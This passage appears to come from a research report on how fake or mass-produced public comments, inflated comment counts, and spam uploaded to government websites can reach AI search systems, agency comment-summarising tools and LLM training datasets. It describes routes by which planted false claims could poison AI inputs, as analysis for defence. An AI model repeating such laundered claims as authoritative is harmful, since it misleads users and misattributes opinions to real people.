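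Hayley Smith of the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Government Technology reprinted the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas utility. He did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

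Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that agency staff tried to verify a sample of the comments by contacting 172 people whose names were on them. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

That was a fair judgement, because even if the five had been a random sample of everyone named on the emails, three out of five would be compatible with a true share of unauthorised emails anywhere between about 15% and 95%. They were not a random sample either, because someone alarmed to learn of a letter in their name may be more likely to reply than someone who sent one and forgot. The three replies are good evidence that some of the emails were unauthorised, but not of whether there were a few dozen or many thousands.

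Staff found other suspicious signs. Several messages that appeared to be from different people came from the same CiviClick address. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule the agency had drafted.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company collected the messages by contacting more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. He later denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools that personalise messages. The reprinted story's headline calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency did not definitively conclude that AI had written the comments.

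Whether AI wrote a letter is a separate question from whether the named sender agreed to it, since people may willingly sign a chatbot's letter and a person can forge one without any software. Even if Clevinger's denial is true, it does not explain why three people had never heard of the letters sent in their names.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. According to Klink, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action against any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) says that opponents, including the gas utility, also wrongly described the rules as a ban on gas appliances.

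Even a small letter campaign can attract a regulator's attention. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, describes at least 85 letters that a software company sent to San Francisco Bay Area air regulators about a rule on gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company, and the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter that the council ran the campaign. The regulator's staff noted the local opposition and recommended a one-year delay, although the letters may not have been the only reason.

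### Inflated counts

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the public comment count on Regulations.gov. A person who attached a file to a comment could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people or organisations, and the website added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

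The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September but did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad compared the number of comments agencies received with the number they posted.

| Proposal | Received | Posted | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land management proposal used in the test | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The test inflated the total |
| Changes to federal grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated total |
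| Safety order for one Airbus Canada aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably inflated, but unproven |
| Rule on federally protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | Largely mass letters, of which the EPA posts one example each |

A large gap does not prove abuse. The last row, for example, covers a comment period that closed after the question had disappeared from the form, and the EPA had posted 47 representative letters from mass campaigns.

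Reporters cited about 500,000 comments on the grant rules as a measure of public interest. The true total, over 164,000, was still very high but only about a third of that figure. The government's published count included numbers that members of the public could type into a form, so the reporters had not misread the website or ignored a disclaimer. VAERS differs because a report on the CDC's website is still presented as the claim of the person who submitted it.

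### How could these abuses affect AI systems?

False content is the most direct risk because its author does not need a stolen name or thousands of supporters. A single petition or piece of written evidence could be enough if an AI search system retrieved it. Security staff would also have no reason to intervene, because the author would be using the website as intended, unlike a spammer who plants a file on a government server.

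A petition or comment can reach an AI system directly only if its text is on a page that software can read. Petitions on the UK Parliament's site are ordinary web pages, but Regulations.gov relies on a script that runs in the visitor's browser, so a crawler that does not run scripts may save an almost empty page. Emails to a regulator may never appear on a web page, in which case an AI system could get information about them only from news stories or official summaries.

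A false identity probably has less effect on a model, unless the name or profession makes the claim more persuasive. If a comment begins "As a cardiologist", an AI summary may report that a cardiologist warned the agency, even though nobody checked the writer's qualifications. A chatbot could also harm the person whose name was stolen by attributing the opinion to them. One victim of the net-neutrality campaign had a similar worry: "Who knows what else has been said falsely under my name?"

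Inflating the number of comments could affect training, since a model may learn a claim better if it sees it many times. But dataset builders commonly remove duplicate documents, and the EPA posts only one example of each mass letter, which has much the same effect. Letters with different wording are harder to remove and may also be harder to detect, since investigators noticed the net-neutrality fraud partly because so many comments were alike.

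AI lets a campaign avoid the duplicate wording that gives away mass-produced letters. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by people and half by GPT-3, an early language model. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates, and on three others they answered the AI-written emails only about 2% less often. Today's models write much better than GPT-3. A campaign could now send 20,000 different letters that all make the same claim, and a program that looks for copies would probably keep most of them.

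An inflated comment total can cause an AI search system to give a misleading answer even if the system retrieves none of the comments. For example, if someone asks how many people commented on the federal grant rules, the system might correctly quote the figure 496,606 from the official page and link to Regulations.gov.

The most exposed AI systems may be the ones agencies use to process comments. Andreu Perez and colleagues describe tools that group repetitive comments and highlight what is distinctive in each, and the Brennan Center discusses using language models to summarise comments. These tools receive submissions directly, so a false claim can reach them without passing through a crawler, a training filter or a search ranking.

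If an agency's tool for summarizing public comments ranks arguments by how often they appear, a campaign of fake letters can change the result. A tool that looks for new arguments should count 20,000 versions of one letter only once, but it may give a fringe claim from a single person its own line in the summary. If the agency then published the summary without saying where the claim came from, the claim would appear in a genuine agency document.

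## How do spammers exploit the search standing of government websites?

Unlike petitioners and commenters, who use government websites to reach officials or the public, spammers use them to rank higher in search results. Someone who searches for a leaked video or a game cheat may see a file on a state agency's website near the top of the results, click it, and land on a page that runs a scam or installs malware. Marketers call this tactic "parasite SEO" (SEO is search engine optimisation, the practice of making pages rank higher). AI search systems also find many of their sources through search rankings, so raising a page's rank can make a chatbot more likely to use it in an answer.

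### Why a file on a trusted website can rank well

Search engines treat a link as a rough vote for the page it points to. PageRank, the ranking system Google started with, gives more weight to votes from pages that have many good links themselves. In the version that Google's founders published in 1998, a page's score was:

score = (1 − d) + d × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of each page's score ÷ its number of outgoing links)

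Here d is a constant, usually 0.85. Suppose a page has a score of 100, in arbitrary units, and links to 20 others. It adds 0.85 × 100 ÷ 20 = 4.25 to the score of each. A page with a score of 1 and the same number of links adds only about 0.04, so one link from a prominent page can be worth a hundred from obscure ones. Google says PageRank has changed a lot since then but is still part of its core ranking.

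Links from newspapers, universities and other agencies help the government pages they point to rank higher in search, but they don't explain why a spammer's file would rank well. A PDF attached to a complaint form usually has no links from the agency's own pages, so it gains little from PageRank unless the spammer supplies links from elsewhere.

The file can also benefit from the rest of the website because Google uses "site-wide signals". Google explains in its spam policies that it generally presumes a page, even a new one, to be about as good as the other pages on the same domain. Good site-wide signals do not guarantee that every page ranks highly, and Google does not publish how much they count.

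The .gov ending itself apparently gives no ranking advantage. In January 2020, Google's John Mueller answered "No" when asked whether .gov addresses get a ranking benefit, Search Engine Roundtable reported. The outlet suggests that people believe they do because many government sites have a lot of good links. Matt Cutts, also of Google, had said much the same about links from university sites, according to Digital Inspiration's *Text Links from .edu or .gov Domains Are Not Special to Google*. Outsiders cannot inspect Google's systems to confirm this, but it fits the behaviour of spammers, who also make heavy use of university websites and free website builders. Marketing companies sell "domain authority" scores as measures of a site's standing, but these are the companies' own estimates, and Google mentions no such score in its guide to its ranking systems.

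### Google's rules against borrowed reputation

The clearest evidence that outsiders can borrow a website's search rank is Google's rule against it. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says the company introduced the rule in 2024 to stop people from publishing third-party content on a trusted website just to exploit its reputation. Google's examples include a medical website that hosts an outsider's page about the "best casinos". In November 2024, Google added that its systems now assess sections of a site independently, so a section that had benefited from site-wide signals might lose traffic (Google, 2024).

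When Google's staff review a suspicious section of a website, they consider whether its design and quality match the rest of the site, whether anyone accepts responsibility for the text, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. These questions come close to asking who wrote the text and what the host checked. However, the reviewers are deciding whether the section deserves the host's search rank, which they could do without checking any factual claims.

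Since 30 August 2026, penalties that Google's reviewers impose on part of a site under the policy no longer affect what users see in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead classify that part as separate, so that it ranks on its own merits over time but doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals. Publishers had complained about the policy, and EU regulators found that it pushed down news sites that carried content from commercial partners, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

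Neither version would do much about petitions or public comments. Google exempts forums, comment sections and other places designed for user content, and a parliament does not publish petitions to help them rank in search results. Spam files that strangers upload fall under separate rules against hacked content and user-generated spam. A well-written petition based on a myth probably breaks none of these rules.

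### How spam gets onto official websites

The simplest method is to upload a file through a public form. For example, an agency may let visitors attach a document to a complaint, and its software saves the attachment in a folder that anyone can open. The file then has an address on the agency's domain and can appear in search results once a crawler finds it. *Search-Spam Campaigns Exploit Public Uploads on Trusted Domains*, published by The Drop Times, reports that the security team of Drupal, a program for running websites, has warned about this arrangement. A shared calendar that accepts files from the public creates the same problem. Unpatched software can also let intruders add pages to a site that has no upload form.

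Spammers can also exploit a government website without putting a file on its server. A faulty redirect lets anyone create a link that begins with an agency's address but sends the visitor elsewhere. According to Gizmodo's *DOJ's Amber Alert Website Is Redirecting Visitors to Hardcore Porn*, porn sites used one on a US Justice Department website about missing children, probably to improve their Google rankings. Spammers also buy expired web addresses. Google's examples of this abuse include a former government agency's site that now carries commercial links.

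In 2023 John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, found PDFs advertising hacking services on the websites of several US states and counties and of universities including Stanford and Yale. SC Media reported that the federal Administration for Community Living was also affected. The advertisers offered to break into Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat accounts. TechCrunch, which first reported the story, concluded that the services were most likely fake and existed only to draw paying traffic, according to TechRadar's *Criminals publish ads for hacking services on US government websites*. Scott-Railton compared the files to "opportunistic infections" that appear when a website has misconfigured services or unpatched software. An IT company's blog post, Discus' *Scammers Advertise Hacking Services On US Government Websites* (2023), names an outdated plug-in as a possible cause, but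 it is weaker evidence than Scott-Railton's account.

The problem had returned or persisted by January 2025, when The Intercept's *Government Sites Across the U.S. Are Awash in Hardcore Porn* (2025) listed obscene titles found on the websites of Louisiana, the Federal Judicial Center and a CDC service called SimpleReport. A banner at the top of the CDC site identified it as an "official website of the United States government".

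Late that year, Brian Penny, a freelance journalist, found an advertisement on the Nevada transport department's website for software that "undresses" people in photographs. He then found similar material at 38 government agencies in 18 states and three countries, according to Dakota Smith in *Porn advertisers target California secretary of state's website*. Because Penny was specifically looking for affected agencies, his count doesn't show what share of government websites had the problem. The agencies gave different explanations, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Websites Are Hosting PDFs Promoting Porn and Scams* and The Lawrence Times' *Kansas attorney general site hosts illicit content in apparent national scam campaign* (2025).

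| Agency | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Mojave Desert Air Quality Management District | Someone uploaded the files through its online complaint portal |
| California Secretary of State | Someone attacked a portal for uploading documents |
| Washington Department of Veterans Affairs | Spammers probably used tools open to the public, such as a group calendar |
| Indiana Department of Health | Bots targeted three of its public applications |
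| Nevada Department of Transportation | It pointed to its software supplier, Granicus |
| Kansas Attorney General | It declined to answer |

Granicus, which serves thousands of public bodies, said people had "abused" certain public services and that Google had then indexed the files automatically. It denied any security breach or release of sensitive data. The company has an obvious interest in denying a breach, but the security researcher Dominic Alvieri also concluded that nobody had exploited the affected sites, according to SC Media's *AI-generated porn pushed via hijacked State.gov sites*. Granicus cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the affected websites do not use its products.

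The Mojave district's webmaster, Martial Haprov, could not understand why the intruders had neither stolen data nor planted malware. They probably wanted visibility in search results, a motive that *AI porn on state websites* (Brestovansky, 2025) suggests for a similar page in Hawaii. On the Kansas attorney general's website, the links stopped working within days but still appeared on Google. An agency can therefore delete a file and still have its name next to an obscene title in the results.

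### Millions of clickbait PDFs

Press reports show that spam reaches official websites, but they don't explain how the whole business works. In *From Attachments to SEO*, Stivala, Graziano and colleagues (2023) studied 176,208 PDFs that two security companies had collected between December 2020 and June 2021. Many were clickbait PDFs, which contain no malware but show a picture, such as a fake "I am not a robot" box, that leads to a harmful website when clicked. The team sorted the files by appearance and found that three large groups made up 89% of the collection. Searches on Google and Bing showed that spammers were distributing such files through search results. Researchers had previously thought of malicious PDFs mainly as email attachments.

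In the follow-up, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns*, Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues (2024) investigated where the files were stored. A typical clickbait PDF has its bait on the first page and 13 to 30 links to other clickbait PDFs on later pages. These links help the files rise in search rankings. The researchers took links from PDFs that security companies had supplied, checked daily whether each link still worked, and collected more links from the files they downloaded.

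Over 17 months, including a three-month setup phase, the study gathered 4,648,939 links on 177,835 hosts (individual site addresses, not institutions). Of those links, 2,710,959 (58%) returned a clickbait PDF at least once during the main phase. The others were dead or led to something else, although the full total is often described as a count of PDFs.

A clickbait PDF stayed online for about five months on average, while earlier work cited in the paper found that phishing pages lasted only a day or two. Spammers kept adding new files to 1,818 web domains throughout the 13 months of daily checks. Browsers gave users little protection because Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind many browser warnings, included only 0.4% of the links.

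More than half of the websites that Stivala and colleagues could examine ran outdated software. But few of those had a known flaw that would let a stranger upload any file, so the researchers doubt that such flaws were the main route spammers used. About one website in six used a common type of file-management add-on, and many versions of these add-ons were vulnerable.

The study is large, but it offers limited evidence about government websites because it gives no separate figure for them. Among websites outside the big hosting services, education was the largest category the researchers could identify, with 204,679 links, but they could not categorise over two million others. More than 40,000 of the addresses belonged to Weebly, a website builder that offers free subdomains. Spammers evidently do not need a government's reputation in particular, and may settle for any established web domain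 that lets them upload files cheaply.

The team also tested whether warning site owners would help. In December 2022 it divided about 17,700 site addresses into two equal groups and emailed the contacts for one group three times in a month. The warned sites removed 29.6% of the reported PDFs, compared with 6.1% at unwarned sites. The true effect may be larger, because some organisations had websites in both groups and may have cleaned up all of them after one email. But 97% of the warned sites later served clickbait PDFs that the researchers had not seen before, because most owners had deleted files without blocking the route spammers used to upload them. One recipient refused to delete the files, arguing that a PDF with a link behind a fake security check was not phishing.

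### Counting affected sites through copyright requests

UpGuard, a cybersecurity company, found that it could use Google's public data on copyright removal requests to count government and university websites affected by spam, without scanning the sites. Spammers often use the names of popular performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for adult content, to attract people looking for leaked videos. The performers hire companies that search for their names and ask Google to remove the results under US copyright law. Google's data on these requests includes the official websites where the names appeared.

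UpGuard started with lists of known performers and of websites that distribute leaked videos. It looked up who had sent requests about those websites, then which other websites the same people and companies had reported, and repeated the process to find more. The senders included film studios, football leagues and the American Mathematical Society, so UpGuard used a language model to remove a small number of requests unrelated to adult content. Finally, it picked out the requests about government and education websites.

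The first results, published in July 2026, covered 2,167 web domains. UpGuard's current figures leave out 1,477 requests, many of them specious, that the operator of the adult site Chaturbate sent in bulk between July and September 2017.

| | First count | Current count |
|---|---|---|
| Government web domains | 646 | 496 |
| Education web domains | 1,521 | 1,303 |
| All web domains | 2,167 | 1,799 |
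| Removal requests | 384,286 | 382,809 |

The bulk requests made up only 0.4% of the total, but leaving them out removed 17% of the web domains. A few careless requests can therefore distort this kind of count, and smaller batches of mistaken requests may remain in the data.

Even a careful request does not prove that anyone compromised a website. A performer might share a name with a student or staff member, or a spammer may have used a public upload form. UpGuard treats the requests as a sign of a likely compromise but has not examined each server. Dan Purcell, who runs a company that protects performers' content, told Riverfront Times that such requests are legally doubtful because the institutions are not knowingly distributing anything. His company contacts the institutions' security teams instead.

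Google removed 132,266 of the 629,583 reported URLs from its results, or 21%. It took no action on 74%, and another 3% were not in its index. UpGuard does not give Google's reasons. A spam page that contains a performer's name and a link, but none of her pictures, may not infringe her copyright, so Google could reject a copyright request even when the page is spam. The institutions may have deleted many of the pages themselves, so Google's figures do not show that the URLs it had not removed were "still up and running", as Riverfront Times concluded.

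The number of official web domains in these requests rose from 80 in 2020 to 675 in 2025, and the government ones from 18 to 183. UpGuard believes the abuse has grown but acknowledges that detection has improved much faster. Only 336 copyright owners had ever reported an official website in this way by the end of 2020, compared with 9,742 by the end of 2025. With so many more owners reporting, the count would have risen even if spammers had done nothing new.

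Google can rank a website's other pages lower in search results if the site has a large number of valid copyright removals. Spam that draws such removals to a health department's website could, in principle, make the department's own advice harder to find, although UpGuard reports no case of this.

### Could a fringe claim spread in the same way?

People can clearly benefit from ranking signals they did not earn. Google's policy is based on that assumption, and Stivala and colleagues describe clickbait PDFs among the first ten results for some searches. It is unknown how much the host contributes to those rankings, because the files also link to one another and repeat popular search terms. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to place the same file on an official website and an obscure one and compare where the two copies rank.

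Nearly all of the material in these investigations was commercial spam, such as pornography, game cheats and supposed hacking services, and none of it was an argument about vaccines or any other fringe claim. But neither large study could easily have found such an argument. UpGuard looked only at complaints about adult content. Stivala and colleagues kept only PDFs with at least five links to other PDFs and an average of at least one such link per page, which an essay against vaccination would not have had.

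Spammers and promoters of fringe claims also want different things from a host. A spammer needs the website to keep its search standing long enough for the link to appear in results, and does not care whether visitors believe that the Kansas attorney general recommends "DeepNude AI". Such spam is not credibility laundering, because hardly anyone would mistake the advertisement for the agency's own view. Someone promoting a fringe claim would also want readers to trust the host, and a sober-looking report under an official banner might earn that trust.

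But such a person would have little reason to smuggle in a file, because agencies delete smuggled files when they notice them, while a petition or public comment may stay online for years. If a petition used a phrase that few other pages contain, it could also rank well without thousands of links from other files. Someone who searched for that phrase, or asked an AI search system about it, might find the petition among a handful of results.

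## How does text from government websites enter training data?

An AI search system may find a petition soon after it is published, but a model can learn from it in training only if a dataset builder has collected a copy. Builders get text from government websites in three main ways. They take it from a general crawl of the web, pick it out of existing web datasets with an allowlist (a list of domains or address patterns to admit), or download an official collection in bulk.

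### General web crawls

Many builders of language models start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly saves copies of public web pages. Its October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), a post on Common Crawl's own blog, reports that the Mozilla Foundation found 64% of 47 language models had used filtered versions of these archives, which also supplied over 80% of the training text for GPT-3.

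Common Crawl cannot visit the whole web, so it limits how many pages it takes from each site. Sebastian Nagel, one of its engineers, explained the method in reply to *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (2022) and Stegrell's *Mixture of questions* (2023). The crawler learns of new pages from links and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish. The number of pages it samples from a domain depends on the domain's "harmonic centrality", a measure of how close it is to the rest of the web. Chance also affects which new addresses the crawler adds.

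Common Crawl defines the measure as follows:

harmonic centrality = the sum, over all other domains, of 1 ÷ the number of links on the shortest path between the two

If 1,000 domains link to a popular hub and the hub links to a new site, the new site gets a harmonic centrality score of 501, with 1 point from the hub and ½ from each of the 1,000 domains. A site with links from 100 obscure domains that have no inbound links would score only 100. One link from a prominent site can therefore outweigh many from obscure ones. This is also true of PageRank, but Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate with networks of spam pages.

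Because the score can belong to a whole domain, a petition on a White House address can benefit from links to the White House's other pages. The crawler may pick up a petition that no other website links to if it finds the petition's address in a sitemap or elsewhere on the site. Google's site-wide signals also help little-known pages, but they affect search rankings, not whether anyone saves a copy of the page.

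Common Crawl's March 2025 archive contained about 440 pages per .gov site address and about 52 per .com address, based on its published totals. This is consistent with the ranking favouring official sites, but agencies may just have larger websites than the average shop or blog. Pages from .gov sites still made up only 0.44% of the archive.

A few websites with long documents can still supply much of the text that remains after filtering. C4, the Google dataset that Freilich's essay mentions, is a cleaned version of Common Crawl's April 2019 archive, with about 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that patents.google.com supplied more of those tokens than any other website, and that another patent site, patents.com, was in the top ten. Addresses ending in .gov also supplied a significant portion of the text,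 whereas the US military's .mil sites supplied about 34 million tokens, or 0.02%.

Patents are official documents, but these copies came from a Google address, so a count of .gov pages would miss them. More than a tenth came from patent offices that require a language other than English, so Google had probably translated many of them by machine. Software had also converted scans of some of the older patents into text, which tends to produce misspelled and missing words.

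The C4 figures describe a single archive from 2019, and patents may rank lower in newer web datasets. Dodge and colleagues also point out a more lasting problem: crawled text often comes without information about its authors. Dataset builders can easily count the pages from each website, but they can't easily tell how many pages on a government site were written by outsiders.

It is also hard to tell how much of a particular website the archives contain. Anyone can look up an address in Common Crawl's index, but Common Crawl's ordinary data products do not include its estimate of how many up-to-date pages it holds from a site. Long files may be incomplete. The crawler cut files off at 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and now cuts them off at 5 MiB, so a long report attached to a complaint form could be missing its end.

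### Address allowlists

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, set out to build a training dataset with little copyright risk. Part of their 211-billion-token dataset comes from what they call a "pseudo-crawl". Instead of visiting websites, they searched three existing web datasets for pages whose addresses matched a list of patterns, including:

- ".gov/" and ".mil/", for US government and military sites
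- ".gov.", for countries that put their own ending after "gov", as in www.gov.uk
- ".europa.eu/", for European Union institutions
- ".int/", for international organisations

A separate list admits about 50 sites with permissive licences, such as Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg.

The team includes government pages mainly for legal reasons. US law gives no copyright to the federal government's own works. Other government websites supply about 11 billion tokens, roughly 5% of the dataset. For these, the team relies on fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and on EU exceptions for text and data mining. It argues that governments publish to inform the public, that training a model serves the same purpose, and that a free dataset does not compete with a government website. It also describes the content as mostly public announcements and other material of public interest.

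This description fits a health department's press release better than a petition on the same website. A petition's author is usually not a federal employee, so the copyright exemption for federal works doesn't cover the text, even if a federal agency publishes it. The team partly addresses this by dropping pages with phrases such as "All Rights Reserved", but few people put a copyright notice on a petition. The team also treats every .gov site as federal, although states, counties and cities use .gov addresses too.

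Two team members checked the domains on the list, online or in the Internet Archive, to confirm that they belonged to governments. After the pseudo-crawl, the team reviewed the data by hand and removed spam websites with similar names. This review is necessary because simple patterns can match the wrong sites. Software that looks for ".gov." anywhere in a site's address will accept "benefits.gov.example.com", which the owner of example.com can create.

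Removing fake government sites does not remove spam from real ones, such as the clickbait PDFs on state agencies' websites, which had genuine government addresses. Nguyen and colleagues also filter out obscene and adult text, which would probably catch many of the pornographic files, and their manual review may have caught others. But a sober petition based on a myth has no obvious feature that would lead either check to reject it.

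### Testing four addresses

The patterns can be tried on four kinds of page that outsiders help to fill.

| Page | Site address | Matching pattern |
|---|---|---|
| White House petition | petitions.whitehouse.gov/ | .gov/ |
| VAERS page | vaers.hhs.gov/ | .gov/ |
| European Parliament petition | www.europarl.europa.eu/ | .europa.eu/ |
| UK Parliament petition | petition.parliament.uk/ | None |

The UK Parliament petition fails only because its address is on parliament.uk, which doesn't match ".gov." as the British government's www.gov.uk does. The list would therefore exclude select committee reports, which MPs have investigated and agreed, but admit an anonymous person's petition to the White House.

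A match makes a page eligible for the dataset but doesn't guarantee its inclusion. The page must also appear in one of the three web datasets that the team searched, so a crawler must have saved it and that dataset's builders must have kept it. It must then contain none of the copyright phrases and pass MixtureVitae's other filters. Crawlers probably missed many VAERS reports, because the reports are behind a search form. They are more likely to find the pages that explain the database and give its warnings.

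A page that matches no allowlist pattern may still enter training data. MixtureVitae also accepts pages that mention a permissive licence, such as a Creative Commons licence. A dataset builder who takes text straight from Common Crawl may not use an allowlist at all.

### Bulk collections

Crawlers may save almost empty pages from Regulations.gov because the site relies on scripts, but a bulk download avoids this. Schroeder (2022) announced a feature that lets the public download agency documents and comments in *Bulk Data Download is here on Regulations.Gov!*. The Registry of Open Data on AWS, a catalogue of public datasets on Amazon's servers, also lists an unofficial copy. Regulations.gov holds about 27 million items, and its programming interface gives each user only 1,000 an hour, so one person would need about three years to fetch everything. The copy's creators pooled many people's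 access keys to download the items faster, and they also extracted the text from PDFs. A dataset builder could now add millions of public comments with little effort.

The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, seems to leave out most or all of the public comments on Regulations.gov. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) explains that the site contains both agencies' documents and the public's comments, but says that the collection uses the plain-text documents "published by U.S. federal agencies". This wording could be ambiguous, since an agency also publishes the comments it receives. The number of documents is better evidence. The collection holds 225,196 documents from Regulations.gov. In 2019 alone, the site posted over 2.2 million public submissions, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, while agencies posted 21,699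 rules, proposed rules and notices. At those rates, 225,196 documents would be about ten years of agency documents or about five weeks of comments. The collection could still include a few comments.

It is harder to tell whether KL3M, a collection of 132 million documents, includes public comments. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) lists 1,279,349 documents from Regulations.gov, nearly six times as many as the Common Pile, but doesn't specify whether comments are among them. Many must be something other than rules, proposed rules and notices, because agencies posting those at the 2019 rate would need 59 years to reach that total, and the website opened only in 2003. The rest could be comments, or studies and other supporting material that agencies post alongside their rules. The paper mentions "public commentary" among the kinds of text in its sources, but not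 in connection with Regulations.gov.

Both collections contain plenty of other text by outsiders.

| Material | Documents in the Common Pile | Documents in KL3M | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 20.3 million | 6.6 million | Applicants and their lawyers |
| Company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No separate collection | 74.1 million | Companies |
| GovInfo, the government's online publications | 2.7 million | 15.3 million | Mostly officials, but also witnesses at hearings |
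| Regulations.gov | 225,196 | 1.3 million | Agencies, possibly also commenters |
| PubMed Central papers | 4.1 million | No separate collection | Researchers |
| Pages from federal websites | No separate collection | 3.2 million | Agencies and perhaps outsiders |

The Common Pile includes published patent applications as well as granted patents. The patent office can publish an application before an examiner has decided on it, and the application may never be granted. Some of this text has therefore not passed even the limited checks that a granted patent has passed.

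The hearing transcripts on GovInfo contain both official and outside text. A congressional committee publishes what its witnesses said, whether or not its members believed them. Each transcript names the speakers, so readers can tell a senator's words from an activist's.

A model in training may not see the part of a document that identifies its author. The Common Pile trained its models on stretches of 4,096 tokens, while half the patents in KL3M are longer than about 8,900. The two projects count tokens slightly differently, but a typical patent clearly won't fit in one stretch. A stretch from the middle could include a predicted experiment but not the title page that shows the text is from a patent.

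### Low legal risk is a different test from accuracy

KL3M's builders evaluated each source with three legal tests, in this order:

1. Was the material free of copyright when someone created it, as with works by federal employees?
2. If not, has it entered the public domain since then?
3. If it is still under copyright, does its licence allow training without serious restrictions?

None of these tests checks whether the text is true, so the results can look odd if reliability is the main concern. KL3M leaves out Wikipedia, where volunteers remove errors and demand sources, because Wikipedia's licence requires attribution and requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms. Patents pass the second test, so their predicted experiments enter the training data. The Common Pile and MixtureVitae include Wikipedia because they accept its licence.

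Bommarito and colleagues write that government documents are often "authoritative, fact-checked information" that experts have reviewed, and that they are factually more reliable than much of what builders scrape from the web. This is plausible for two of their examples, a federal laboratory's testing protocol and a geological survey. But about 975 billion of KL3M's 1,348 billion tokens, or 72%, come from company filings with the SEC. Companies wrote those filings to meet legal requirements, and the SEC does not vouch for their accuracy. The filings are still more reliable than anonymous comments, since a company can face penalties for misleading investors, but they are not the kind of government document that would justify the general claim.

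Legal rules can still help with accuracy incidentally, when they require a builder to check who wrote a text. Kandpal and colleagues warn about "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. The team therefore took material only from sources where it was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. License laundering resembles credibility laundering, because in both cases people rely on the distributor and lose track of the author. A builder who applied the team's licence rule strictly to Regulations.gov would have a reason to leave out public comments, however accurate they were. Rules that depend only on the web address, such as MixtureVitae's patterns, do not help with accuracy in this way.

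MixtureVitae's builders had good reasons to care about copyright and were open about their aims. Their results also make the approach attractive to others. In tests with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the dataset beat the other permissively licensed datasets on average and came close to some leading web datasets. The ten benchmarks in the main comparison cover general knowledge, reading and common-sense reasoning, and were not designed to show whether a model would repeat a false claim from a petition.

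### Has the blocking of AI crawlers raised the government share?

Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence of a sharp increase in websites blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023. Common Crawl leaves out pages that a site blocks in its robots.txt file, which lists instructions for crawlers. If news sites and other publishers block crawlers and government agencies don't, government text could become a larger share of the data. For example, suppose government pages supply 2% of a dataset and publishers who later block crawlers supply 20%. Without those publishers, the government share rises to 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5%, a quarter more than before, even though no agency has published anything new.

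The raw crawl shows no such rise. In Common Crawl's yearly figures, .gov and .mil addresses made up 0.48% of pages in 2022, 0.47% in 2023, 0.44% in 2024, 0.43% in 2025 and 0.44% in 2026. Changes in the crawler's method seem to matter more. The share fell from 1.27% in 2016 to 0.42% in 2017, the year Common Crawl began to use harmonic centrality instead of a list of sites from a search engine. Official sites may still do well under the present ranking, despite their smaller share.

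These figures do not rule out an effect on training data. They count pages, not words, and cover only US addresses, so they exclude www.gov.uk and the European Union's sites. When a newspaper blocks the crawler, Common Crawl can also replace the newspaper's pages with others, such as pages from online shops, that dataset builders may later discard. The government share of the filtered dataset could then rise even if its share of the crawl stayed the same. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same filters to crawls from before and after the blocking began and compare the resulting datasets.

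Blocking may have a larger effect by changing which sources builders choose. A builder worried about lawsuits or publishers' objections can turn to material that is clearly legal to use, and governments are among the largest suppliers of it. Kandpal and colleagues describe KL3M as consisting almost exclusively of government documents, apparently counting the company filings among them. A model trained only on KL3M would get nearly all of its text from official sources, whereas those sources supply well under 1% of the pages in a general crawl. KL3M's builders say it may not be enough for every use and suggest combining it with other licensed data, which would usually lower the official share.

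## Do quality filters and mixing weights favour official-looking text?

A model may train on a collected page six times or not at all. Dataset builders use quality filters to discard most of what they collect. They then choose mixing weights, which set each source's share of training and often involve repeating a source several times.

Neither quality filters nor mixing weights seem to reward an official appearance as such. The common filters favour text that explains something, and one of them treats press releases worse than forum posts. Mixing weights have raised the share of one small government collection in training data and limited the share of much larger ones. But nobody seems to have measured how either step affects petitions, public comments and other government-hosted submissions, so the evidence about them is indirect.

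### How a quality classifier works

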